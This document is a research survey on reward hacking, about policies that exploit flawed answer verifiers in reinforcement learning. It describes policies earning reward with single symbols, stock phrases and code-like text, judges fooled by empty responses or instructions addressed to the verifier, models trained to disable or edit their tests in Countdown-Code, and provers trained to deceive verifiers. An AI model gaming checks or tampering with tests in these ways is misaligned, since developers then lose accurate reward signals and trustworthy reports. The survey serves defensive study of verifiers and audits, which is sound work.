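When a rule-based checker rejects a correct answer during training, the model gets zero reward, as it would for a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Fixing these errors raised the trained model's accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

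### A second check that can overrule the rules

Huang and colleagues' remedy was a hybrid verifier, in which a language model re-examines only the answers that the rules reject. Let t_r be the recall of the rules and t_m the share of the remaining correct answers that the model accepts. Let f_r and f_m be the corresponding rates for wrong answers. Then

hybrid recall = t_r + (1 − t_r)·t_m

hybrid rate of accepting wrong answers = f_r + (1 − f_r)·f_m

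On DeepScaleR, the collection used in most of the training experiments, the rules accepted 93.5% of correct answers. An off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted half of the correct answers the rules had rejected, which raised recall to 96.8%. Precision fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.6%.

The team then used each verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training with the rules alone raised the model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%. Training with the hybrid raised it to 57.3% but took about a quarter longer. Training for longer with the rules alone did not raise accuracy to the hybrid's level.

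In the second formula, f_r is almost zero, so the hybrid accepts wrong answers at nearly the rate f_m. The rules correctly reject nonsense, but the model can then override them, so the rules give no protection against an output that the model wrongly accepts.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model to improve the second check. GPT-4o labelled answers from a stronger model, and the small model wrote several analyses of each answer. The team kept the analyses whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's and trained the small model on about 20,000 of them.

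On the answers that the rules had rejected, which were the difficult ones, the verifier's average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. The hybrid's overall recall, averaged across the four collections, rose from about 95.7% to 96.8%, while its precision stayed at about 98%. The fine-tuned verifier could therefore improve the hybrid only slightly, even if nothing went wrong.

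After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier surged, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy eventually fell steeply. The verifier was rewarding single symbols and long strings of meaningless characters, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. The best checkpoint from the run scored 55.6%, barely more than training with the rules alone achieved.

The same thing happened on two other collections. On a second set of mathematics problems, the best score was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rules. On science questions, the best score was 35.9%, slightly below the model's 36.4% before any training.

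Two published examples show how the verifier's written analysis went wrong. In one, the policy's answer was a single symbol. The verifier treated it as an expression containing the correct answer, then gave an argument that this expression equalled the reference. In the other, the verifier's analysis described a string of random characters as equivalent to the reference, with no argument.

The fine-tuning data probably explain part of the failure. The answers in them came from a capable model trying to solve the problems, so the verifier could learn to recognise equivalent notation but saw few nonsensical answers to reject. The static test used the same kind of answers, so it could not reveal that the verifier was poor at rejecting nonsense.

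The prompts may also have contributed. In the static tests, the untrained model's prompt left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question but not that instruction. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues also trained policies with two verifiers from other teams, the generative general-verifier and the discriminative xVerify. The table compares all four verifiers. Precision and recall are for answers that the rules rejected, and the fourth column comes from a separate test with deliberately bad answers.

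| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Bad answers accepted | Reward hacking in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf 1.5B model | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | Not detected |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | Yes |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 90% | 86% | 7.7% | Not detected |
| xVerify (3B) | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | Not detected |

Higher static accuracy did not always lead to more hacking, since general-verifier had the highest recall and the policy trained with it reached 57.0%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two training verifiers, one that agreed with a panel of judges 76% to 82% of the time and one that agreed 92% of the time. The more accurate verifier reduced hacking, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the items for which the policy newly earned credit. Static accuracy is useful evidence, but it can't establish that a verifier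 will withstand training.

### How far the separate judge can be trusted

Huang and colleagues detected the hacking with a separate judge, GPT-4o, whose scores were not used as the reward. At each checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 training problems, and the team compared the average reward from the training verifier with the average from GPT-4o. A growing gap suggested that the policy was exploiting the verifier.

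To validate GPT-4o, two people labelled 1,000 answers, and they agreed with it at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But these were ordinary answers and did not include the kind of nonsense the hacked policy produced.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-4o is much less reliable on empty responses. They found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and after that 94% of them were the same stock phrase introducing a solution, with no solution following it. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in that run, accepted about 90% of the policy's responses.

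Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten responses that contained no answer, such as punctuation marks and stock opening phrases. Each judge also received the question and the reference answer. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a blank space 35.9% of the time, a single punctuation mark up to 24.4% of the time and one opening sentence 53.6% of the time. Across all ten responses and five benchmarks, it accepted them 14.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

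These errors don't undermine the finding that the policy hacked the fine-tuned verifier. If GPT-4o also accepted some of the nonsense, its score for the policy was too high, and the true gap was larger than the measured one. The two also diverged even though the verifier was trained on GPT-4o's labels, which would tend to make them agree.

A small gap is weaker evidence that a policy is not hacking, because an output that fools both judges does not widen the gap. For the runs without detected hacking, the improved accuracy on separate benchmarks is more reassuring. GPT-4o may also have been more reliable in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where it explained its comparison before giving a verdict, than in Zhao and colleagues' test, where it could answer only yes or no.

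A panel of judges would reduce dependence on one model's errors, but perhaps not by much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

### Generative and discriminative verifiers under attack

After seeing the exploits in training, Huang and colleagues built a wider test from 471 DeepScaleR problems. They wrote 13 kinds of bad answers, including single symbols, random text, unsupported claims to be correct and instructions addressed to the verifier, and recorded how often each verifier accepted them.

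Every generative verifier accepted some of these bad answers. One small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of the ones that only explained why they were supposedly correct. The two versions of xVerify accepted, on average, only 0.1% and 0.4% of the bad answers.

The test did not fully predict which models the policy would exploit in training. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter model cut its acceptance of random text from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet the policy used such text to exploit the fine-tuned version but not the original. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original model. However, the same policy model exploited the fine-tuned version, so weakness alone doesn't explain the difference.

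Chance may be part of the answer. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained policies against a language-model judge ten times with different random seeds. On competition mathematics, five of the ten runs collapsed because the policy found outputs that the judge wrongly accepted. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier failed on all three collections, but they used the original model as the verifier in training on only one.

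xVerify has evidence from both kinds of test. In a training run of 550 steps, its reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the gap did not grow. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 6.9% to 21.7%, at least as high as with any other verifier. This was one run, but the low acceptance rates in the probe make luck a less likely explanation.

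Huang and colleagues offer two reasons why discriminative verifiers might be more robust:

- A generative verifier writes text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that text towards acceptance.
- Training a model only to separate correct from incorrect answers may teach it to ignore irrelevant features, while a model trained to write analyses may pick up misleading stylistic cues.

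Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the written analysis is not the main problem. Their general-purpose judges normally answered only yes or no, and many still accepted empty responses. When the team had the judges reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B became easier to fool, with its average acceptance rate rising from 12.6% to 40.4%, while Qwen2.5-72B became harder to fool, with its rate falling from 66.8% to 50.9%.

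The explanation based on training has better support. One of the judges in Zhao and colleagues' test was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that another team had fine-tuned on 160,000 answers labelled correct or incorrect. That training was not designed to resist attacks, yet the judge accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses, compared with 12.6% for the original model. Learning to give direct verdicts seems to help more than just leaving out the analysis. xVerify differs from the generative verifiers in more than its output format, so a cleaner test would train the same model on the same labels with and without written analyses.

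The effect of model size is less clear. In Huang and colleagues' probe, larger models accepted fewer bad answers on average. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models accepted 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.2% at 72 billion. But the largest of these still accepted 10% of the answers that imitated system instructions, and a 72-billion-parameter version specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0% of all bad answers.

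Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that in the same model family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best combined robustness with ordinary accuracy, and the largest models were easier to fool. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of their empty responses but 1.2% of the bad answers in Huang and colleagues' probe.

The prompt is a likely reason for this large difference. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition mathematics. They suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's response. Huang and colleagues' static tests left the question out of the prompt for untrained models, and their probe did too if it used the same prompt.

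As a simple defence in mathematics, developers can leave the question out of the verifier's input, since a verifier can often compare two answers without it. This helps less when the verifier needs the question to interpret the answer. On a set of general reasoning problems, leaving out the question only reduced the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%.

### Whether repairs hold against new exploits

Zhao and colleagues also retrained judges to reject empty responses. They had a language model write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 problems and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually introduces the task without answering it. They labelled these sentences incorrect and added them to the 160,000 ordinary examples.

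The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten test responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.8%, with a worst case of 5.4%. None of the ten responses had appeared in the training data. On ordinary answers, the smaller judge's agreement with human labels was a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, about the same as without the extra examples, so it had not simply become stricter.

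Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge held up fairly well against a broader set of inputs. Li and colleagues used an automatic method to find new short inputs that fool judges, and tested the retrained judge on a large pool of them. Depending on the benchmark, at least one of these inputs fooled it on 2% to 10% of problems, while the original ten almost never did. A typical single input would fool it less often. None of the new inputs worked when the team added them to a wrong solution instead of using them as the whole response.

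When a judge is retrained on exploits, the variety of the examples can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues retrained another judge, Omni-Judge, on exploits found with one group of models, and its acceptance rate for that group fell from 99.1% to zero. For exploits found with other model families, the rate was 32%, no better than the 30% before retraining. When they instead balanced the training examples across nine kinds of exploit, the rate for the other families fell to 10%.

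Blocking known exploits is even less reliable. Li and colleagues filtered their pool of inputs to remove any with special symbols or other suspicious markers. One judge still accepted a remaining input on 94.5% of problems, because ordinary text could fool it too.

They also tested a retrained judge as the reward in reinforcement learning. None of its ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, compared with five of ten for the original judge. On GSM8K, the number of collapses fell from three in ten to none. These results are encouraging, but with no collapses in ten runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

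Rule-based verifiers need similar testing, despite their high precision on ordinary answers. In controlled experiments, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that realistic bugs in verifiers for mathematics, code and software commands let an optimiser earn high reward with incorrect outputs. The paper recommends searching for such bugs before training, and comparing looser and stricter versions of the verifier to find outputs they score differently.

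*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, describes a benchmark in which AI agents use simulated phone apps to carry out tasks. Its verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference action. Rules check exact details such as identification numbers, and a language model judges free text. The team had to fix a flaw after training exposed it.

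The policy exploited this verifier on search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts and success depends heavily on the judge. During reinforcement learning, the policy began to fill its messages with increasingly complex text resembling computer code. The judge accepted these messages even though they contained no useful answer.

Froger and colleagues added a check on message style to every task. They report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but they don't say how many runs they did or how often errors were accepted. A style check can block unreadable code without detecting a well-written false answer, so a policy might still learn a different exploit.

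The team also tested the verifier by altering correct sequences of actions, in some cases in ways that should change the verdict and in others in ways that should not. They acknowledge that such tests catch only behaviour they anticipated. On 450 hand-labelled attempts by agents, the verifier's precision was 99%, but the attempts came from various models run on the benchmark, apparently without being trained against the verifier. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how the repaired verifier would hold up if a policy continued to train against it.

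## Controlled experiments on whether training spreads a checker's errors

Reinforcement learning has led policies to produce single symbols, stock phrases and text that merely resembles code, because an answer checker accepted them. These cases don't establish whether training only preserves accepted errors that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) already made, or makes them more common at the expense of correct answers. Several teams ran controlled experiments on this in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

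Whether training amplifies a verifier's errors or only preserves them affects how a developer should test the verifier. If it only preserves them, a sample of the base model's outputs will show in advance which errors the verifier will reward. But if it amplifies them, an error too rare to appear in that sample can still become common.

### Evidence for inheritance

Random errors seem to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs, with three tests per problem as the verifier. With probability p, they reversed every test result for the whole group of programs the model had written for a problem. For p up to 20%, one 8-billion-parameter model's average score on held-out problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89% it reached with accurate test results. At 30% the loss was 2 points, and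 at 40% it was much larger. With only 90 held-out problems and three to six runs per setting, the true loss at 20% could be about 3 points.

The reason is that each program's update depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. Reversing all the verdicts in a group turns a push towards a program into an equal push away from it. If this happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the accurate one. At p = 20%, the average update is still in the right direction, with 60% of its usual strength.

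This works only because the experimenters drew new random errors each time. A real verifier tends to make the same mistake whenever it checks the same output, and Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors do not model this. In a single run where they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model as judge, the policy's true score peaked at 70% and then fell to 65% while the judge's reward kept rising.

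*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied persistent errors in tests that developers actually use for training. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds. Half of the runs used the original tests for reward and half used the extra tests, with everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the analysis for the main comparison, including the loss that would count as too large (1.5 percentage points).

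The models trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the other group on 292 held-out problems graded with the extra tests, and the upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points. Their training reward was 8.37 points higher, so the weak tests mainly made progress look better than it was.

The accepted errors did not spread either. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter. New 800-step runs with two other model families also showed no increase, although in one family the comparison could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

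Zhang could predict where the errors would occur by testing the base model before training. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs rewarded during training that were wrong. On problems where the audit had found errors, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the untrained models' accepted programs produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did.

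The experiment had little chance of showing a difference, however. Training raised scores on held-out MBPP problems by less than 3 points in both groups, so the models may not have changed enough to exploit anything. The extra tests were also an imperfect measure of correctness. When Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them, only 47.6% were actually wrong. Other causes of failure included faulty extra tests and time limits.

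### Evidence for amplification

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave a model descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked it to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The first of two verifiers, called extensional, checks only whether the rule gives each listed train the right label. This leaves an obvious loophole, because a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The second, called isomorphic, renames the trains and cars before checking, so a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

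The team trained two copies of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. They scored both copies with both verifiers throughout. In the run rewarded by the extensional verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run per verifier, but the runs were otherwise identical, so the loophole probably caused the gap.

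A comparison of finished models is harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano listed names instead of finding a rule on 368 of 1,000 tasks, and GPT-5 mini did so more often when given more computation for reasoning. Models trained without reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) never listed names. But neither did two versions of Olmo 3 trained with it, so RLVR alone doesn't produce the behaviour. Another version of Olmo 3, with longer reinforcement learning, listed names 13 times.

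Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested how much it matters what a model has learned before reinforcement learning. The model has to reach a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file that contains the test. It gets the reward if the test passes, so it can cheat by making the test always pass or by changing the target.

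Only two of eight models learned to cheat when the team started with reinforcement learning. The team then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the cheating rate from almost zero to more than 96% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A Llama model of similar size never learned to cheat.

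The fine-tuning also influenced how the models cheated. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always disabled the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned through reinforcement learning alone changed the target. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify behavior that a model inherits from earlier training, as it did here by making the cheating method in the fine-tuning examples common.

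Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added chosen faults to an accurate verifier:

- When the verifier made random mistakes, learning was slower but reached a similar level.
- When it rejected every correct answer written in English, the models still learned. One switched to Chinese, and another fooled the language detector by repeating English words.
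- When it accepted answers that were nearly right, accuracy stopped improving too early. By about step 50 it accepted almost every wrong answer the model gave, so the reward no longer separated better answers from worse ones.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off too early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero.

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but "python" led the model to write a program and invent the program's output, and training reinforced that habit. In tests with many three-token phrases, a common phrase caused collapse if answers containing it were usually worse than average, and only an early plateau if they were usually better.

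Training with a verifier that makes fewer errors can still produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepted near misses to accept only those on one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the model's final accuracy was lower, possibly because the verifier pushed it to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### Filtering as a baseline

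To say whether training amplifies errors, one needs to know what it would do if it only preserved them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, take this baseline from a known mathematical result. Suppose that training maximises

average reward − β·(KL divergence from the base model)

where β sets how strongly the second term keeps the policy close to the base model. For each prompt, the policy that does this best gives a response y the probability

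π(y) = π_base(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it doesn't, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training lowers the probability of rejected answers and raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, because all accepted answers have the same reward. The proportions among accepted answers therefore stay the same.

For example, a base model might have a probability of 0.2 of answering a prompt correctly, 0.1 of giving a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and 0.7 of giving an answer that the checker rejects. If β is about 0.33, e^(1/β) is about 21. Multiplying the first two probabilities by 21 gives weights of 4.2 and 2.1, while the third stays at 0.7. Dividing the weights by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Errors make up a third of the accepted answers both before and after training.

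Filtering out rejected answers keeps the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers fixed within each prompt, but it can change the ratio across prompts. Suppose a model is sampled equally on two prompts. On the easy one, 49% of its answers are correct and 1% are accepted errors. On the hard one, 1% are correct and 4% are accepted errors. Errors are then 9% of all accepted answers. If filtering removes every rejected answer and the prompts are still sampled equally, errors make up 2% of answers to the easy prompt and 80% of answers to the hard one, so the overall share rises to 41%. An overall rise in accepted errors therefore does not show that training did more than filter.

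A fall in accuracy is better evidence that training did more than filter. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, filtering can only make the correct answer to a prompt more likely. Some of Khalifa and colleagues' models gave up correct solutions for cheating, and accuracy collapsed in the "python" experiment, so filtering alone can't explain either result. Helff and colleagues' result is less clear because the isomorphic score levelled off without falling, and the finished models used lists mostly on hard tasks, where filtering alone could make lists dominate the accepted answers.

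### How training favours the more common answer

Real training takes many small steps instead of jumping straight to the optimal policy, and it often uses a weak KL penalty or, as in Zhang's experiment, none. These steps can change the relative frequencies of accepted answers even when there is only one prompt.

Suppose that each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and that a higher logit makes the response more likely. Let V be the total probability of an accepted answer. A gradient step raises the logit of each accepted answer in proportion to its probability times (1 − V). In the example, V is 0.3, so the correct answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the error's at 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The log-odds of the correct answer against the error therefore grow at the rate

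(0.2 − 0.1)(1 − 0.3) = 0.07

When the checker accepts two answers, the one the model initially produces more often gains on the other, because training reinforces it more. The shift slows as V approaches 1.

If the rejected answers count as a single response, following these steps until the verifier accepts 90% of answers cuts the error's share of accepted answers from a third to about a sixth.

If the starting probabilities are reversed, with 0.1 for the correct answer and 0.2 for the error, the correct answer's share of accepted answers falls from a third to a sixth. Its probability first rises from 0.1 to about 0.17 because the rejected answers disappear, then falls to 0.15 while the reward is still rising. Reward hacking can therefore occur simply because an accepted error started out more common than the correct answer.

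### Errors that many prompts share

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so reinforcing an answer to one prompt can make it more or less likely on others. Li and colleagues isolated this effect with 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The answer was always one of the 100 strings from "00" to "99", and the model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every answer throughout training.

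For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one of 99 wrong strings. The experimenters varied how many problems shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64. This did not change the verifier's error rate, because it still accepted one wrong string per problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and wrong answers made up 12.8% of its rewarded answers on an average problem.

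When the verifier accepted each wrong string on only one problem, that share fell well below its starting value, to 0.025, and accuracy was 97%. When it accepted the same wrong string on every problem, the share ended at 0.160 and accuracy was 84%. A static test of the verifier would have given the same error rate in both cases.

The explanation is that problems push a shared error in opposite directions. Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every problem, and that each problem affects the others equally. A problem on which the verifier accepts the answer pushes it up in proportion to 1 − V, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A problem on which the verifier rejects it pushes it down in proportion to V. If the verifier accepts the answer on a fraction u of the problems, the net push is

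u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

If V is 0.5, an error accepted on a quarter of the problems gets a push of −0.25 and becomes rarer, while one accepted on three quarters gets +0.25 and becomes more common. Once training raises V to 0.9, the push on the second error falls to −0.15, so an error can spread early in training and decline later.

In a real model, u has to weight each problem by how often the model makes the error on it and how strongly that problem affects the others. The formula is also only a guide to the direction of the effect, because Li and colleagues found other effects of about the same size.

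To confirm that shared parameters caused the difference, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model. The effect of sharing the wrong string disappeared, and the separate copies reached 96% accuracy even when all 64 problems had the same wrong string.

### Dependence on the learning rate

The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification. It is an average over ten runs, in which the final share ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and the median of 0.11 was below the starting value. There is much stronger evidence that errors end up more common when more problems share them. This happened at every learning rate (the size of each training step) that didn't make training diverge.

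The share of rewarded answers that were errors rose or fell from its starting value depending on the learning rate and the algorithm. The table shows the average change. Adam is a widely used training algorithm. The first two rows use the exact average reward, while the last row uses groups of eight sampled answers, as is common for language models.

| Training method | Each error accepted on one problem | Same error accepted on all problems |
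|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Sampled groups of eight | −0.103 | +0.663 |

With Adam at the two highest learning rates, 0.01 and 0.03, even errors that the checker accepted on only one problem became more common in all ten runs, and accuracy collapsed. The separate copies of the policy also changed with the learning rate, so large steps must do some harm unrelated to shared parameters.

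When the checker accepted each error on one problem, a strong KL penalty lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. Ordinary training had been removing those errors, but the penalty kept the proportions among accepted answers as they were in the base model, as expected from the filter result.

Li and colleagues also asked which errors a developer should fix first. Their verifier initially accepted two wrong strings per problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to each. One fix removed the shared string and the other removed all the specific ones, so each removed 64 accepted errors. At a learning rate of 0.001, fixing the shared error led to 99% accuracy and fixing the specific ones led to 91%. At 0.003, the difference averaged 38 percentage points. The verifier accepted at least 97% of answers after either fix, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from the training reward.

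The largest gap found was 38 points, with a confidence interval of 22 to 55 points. At the lower learning rate the gap was 8 points, but separate parameters for each problem also produced a gap of 6 points, so sharing parameters may explain little of the 8-point gap. Still, it makes sense to start with wrong answers that the model already gives, and the verifier accepts, on many prompts.

These results suggest that the earlier experiments may have differed because the weak MBPP tests accept different wrong programs on different problems, whereas disabling the test in Countdown-Code works on every problem. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how widely the errors are shared in those experiments. It also doesn't fit perfectly, since the errors in Zhang's experiment stayed about equally common, while the multiplication experiment would predict a decline.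 It is also unclear whether the lists of train names count as a shared error, because they differ in wording from task to task but follow the same strategy. In the multiplication experiment, a shared error was always an identical string that the experimenters had planted before reinforcement learning.

### A general condition for growth

Moya and colleagues derived a condition for the growth of accepted errors that covers any way of sharing parameters. Divide all responses into correct answers (C), accepted errors (E) and rejected answers (R). For each group, let g be the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are errors. With very small training steps, q grows exactly when

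(g_E − g_C)·(g_C − g_R) + q·|g_E − g_C|² > 0

The first term, leakage, is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also tend to favour errors over correct answers. That could happen if a shortcut is the easiest way to produce what the verifier checks for. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It is larger when errors make up more of the accepted answers, because they then supply more of the training signal.

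For a single prompt with one logit for each group, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so the condition is q > 1/2, which matches the earlier result that the more common accepted answer gains. In a network with shared parameters, the first term can be positive, and then errors gain share no matter how rare they are. An audit of the base model's outputs might include none of these errors.

Accuracy can rise even as q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, grows. If p is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q), which rises if p grows fast enough. In a small simulation, accuracy rose throughout the recorded training when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the start when 50% were wrong. The condition applies only to the current moment because the three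 directions change as the model learns.

### What audits add

A developer can't check this condition from the verifier's verdicts, because calculating it requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues proved that training leaves the same record whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because it never uses the correct labels. An alarm based on that record must go off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

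The same reasoning shows that no method of correcting the training can guarantee making errors rarer without making correct answers rarer if it uses only the record. If a method did this in one case, swapping which of the accepted answers are correct would leave the record unchanged. The method would then make the same adjustment, which would now make correct answers rarer without making errors rarer. This limit applies to a KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and the verifier.

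The proof assumes nothing else is known about the task, but Helff and colleagues knew that a real rule should still work after the trains are renamed. This let them detect the lists without anyone labelling answers by hand.

Where no such test exists, a developer can audit some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to adjust each training step:

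1. They estimate the direction in which the probability of accepted errors rises fastest, using the errors found in the audits.
2. They remove the part of this direction that would change the overall acceptance rate.
3. They subtract a multiple of what remains from the ordinary training step.

The second step keeps the adjustment from changing how fast acceptance grows at that moment, so any probability the adjustment takes from accepted errors must go to correct answers. The errors become rarer if the adjustment lowers their probability faster than the verifier's reward raises it.

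In the team's digit-rewriting experiment, training on the verifier's reward alone left only 2.2% of responses correct. With this method, 97.2% were correct when the team audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The second figure matters more, because a developer who can audit everything could simply use the audits as the reward. A program could easily check the answers in this experiment, but human experts could not review a quarter of the responses in a large training run.

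Egashira and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of replacing the faulty verifier with an accurate one on some steps. Where the faults had only made accuracy level off early, using the accurate verifier every tenth step mostly solved the problem. The "python" fault still caused a collapse at that rate, and preventing it required using the accurate verifier every second step. The models usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

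The guarantee behind the audit method assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy makes, that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, and that the verifier and the mix of prompts never change. The experiment did not meet all of these conditions. If a developer adds tests during training, the verifier starts rejecting some errors it used to accept, even if the policy hasn't changed, and the equations don't describe this.

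The analysis also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, as do the calculations by Li and colleagues. But Huang and colleagues found that common rule-based verifiers reject some correct answers. Training may then suppress those answers faster than it adds correct answers that the verifier accepts, so that accuracy falls even while accepted errors become rarer.

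## Training a prover to deceive the verifier on purpose

In most of the cases so far, developers learned of a checker's errors only after a generator had exploited them. A prover-verifier game looks for these errors deliberately. It trains one model, the prover, to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, then trains the verifier to reject them, and repeats. If this works, the verifier becomes harder to fool, and the prover may learn to write correct solutions that are easier to check.

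### Completeness and soundness

These games borrow from interactive proofs, a subject in theoretical computer science. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker but trusted verifier that a claim is true. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, want the verifier to have two properties:

- It is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim.
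- It is sound if no prover can convince it of a false claim.

A complete verifier can reach 100% recall with the right prover, and a sound one has 100% precision with every prover, including those nobody has built yet. Soundness is therefore a much stronger requirement than high static accuracy.

Some tasks allow a nearly sound check without any training. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule. If the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, a bad schedule has a known chance of failing each check, however persuasive the prover is. A schedule that breaks 5% of its requirements will fail at least one of 59 random checks about 95% of the time. But extra checks give a good schedule more chances to fail by mistake. If the organiser misjudges 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 59 only 55% of the time.

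Most solutions that language models write don't break down into checks like these, so the verifier has to learn what to look for.

### Why the verifier should commit first

In Anil and colleagues' game, the verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

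The outcome depends on which of them commits to a strategy first, because the other can then choose the best response. Suppose the prover commits first, half of the claims are true, and the verifier can't tell which without help. The verifier's best response to a message z is to say "yes" with probability q(z), the share of true claims among those for which the prover sends z. Informative messages make q(z) high for some messages and low for others, but its average is always 1/2. Since −log is a convex function, the prover's loss satisfies

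average of −log q(z) ≥ −log(1/2) ≈ 0.69

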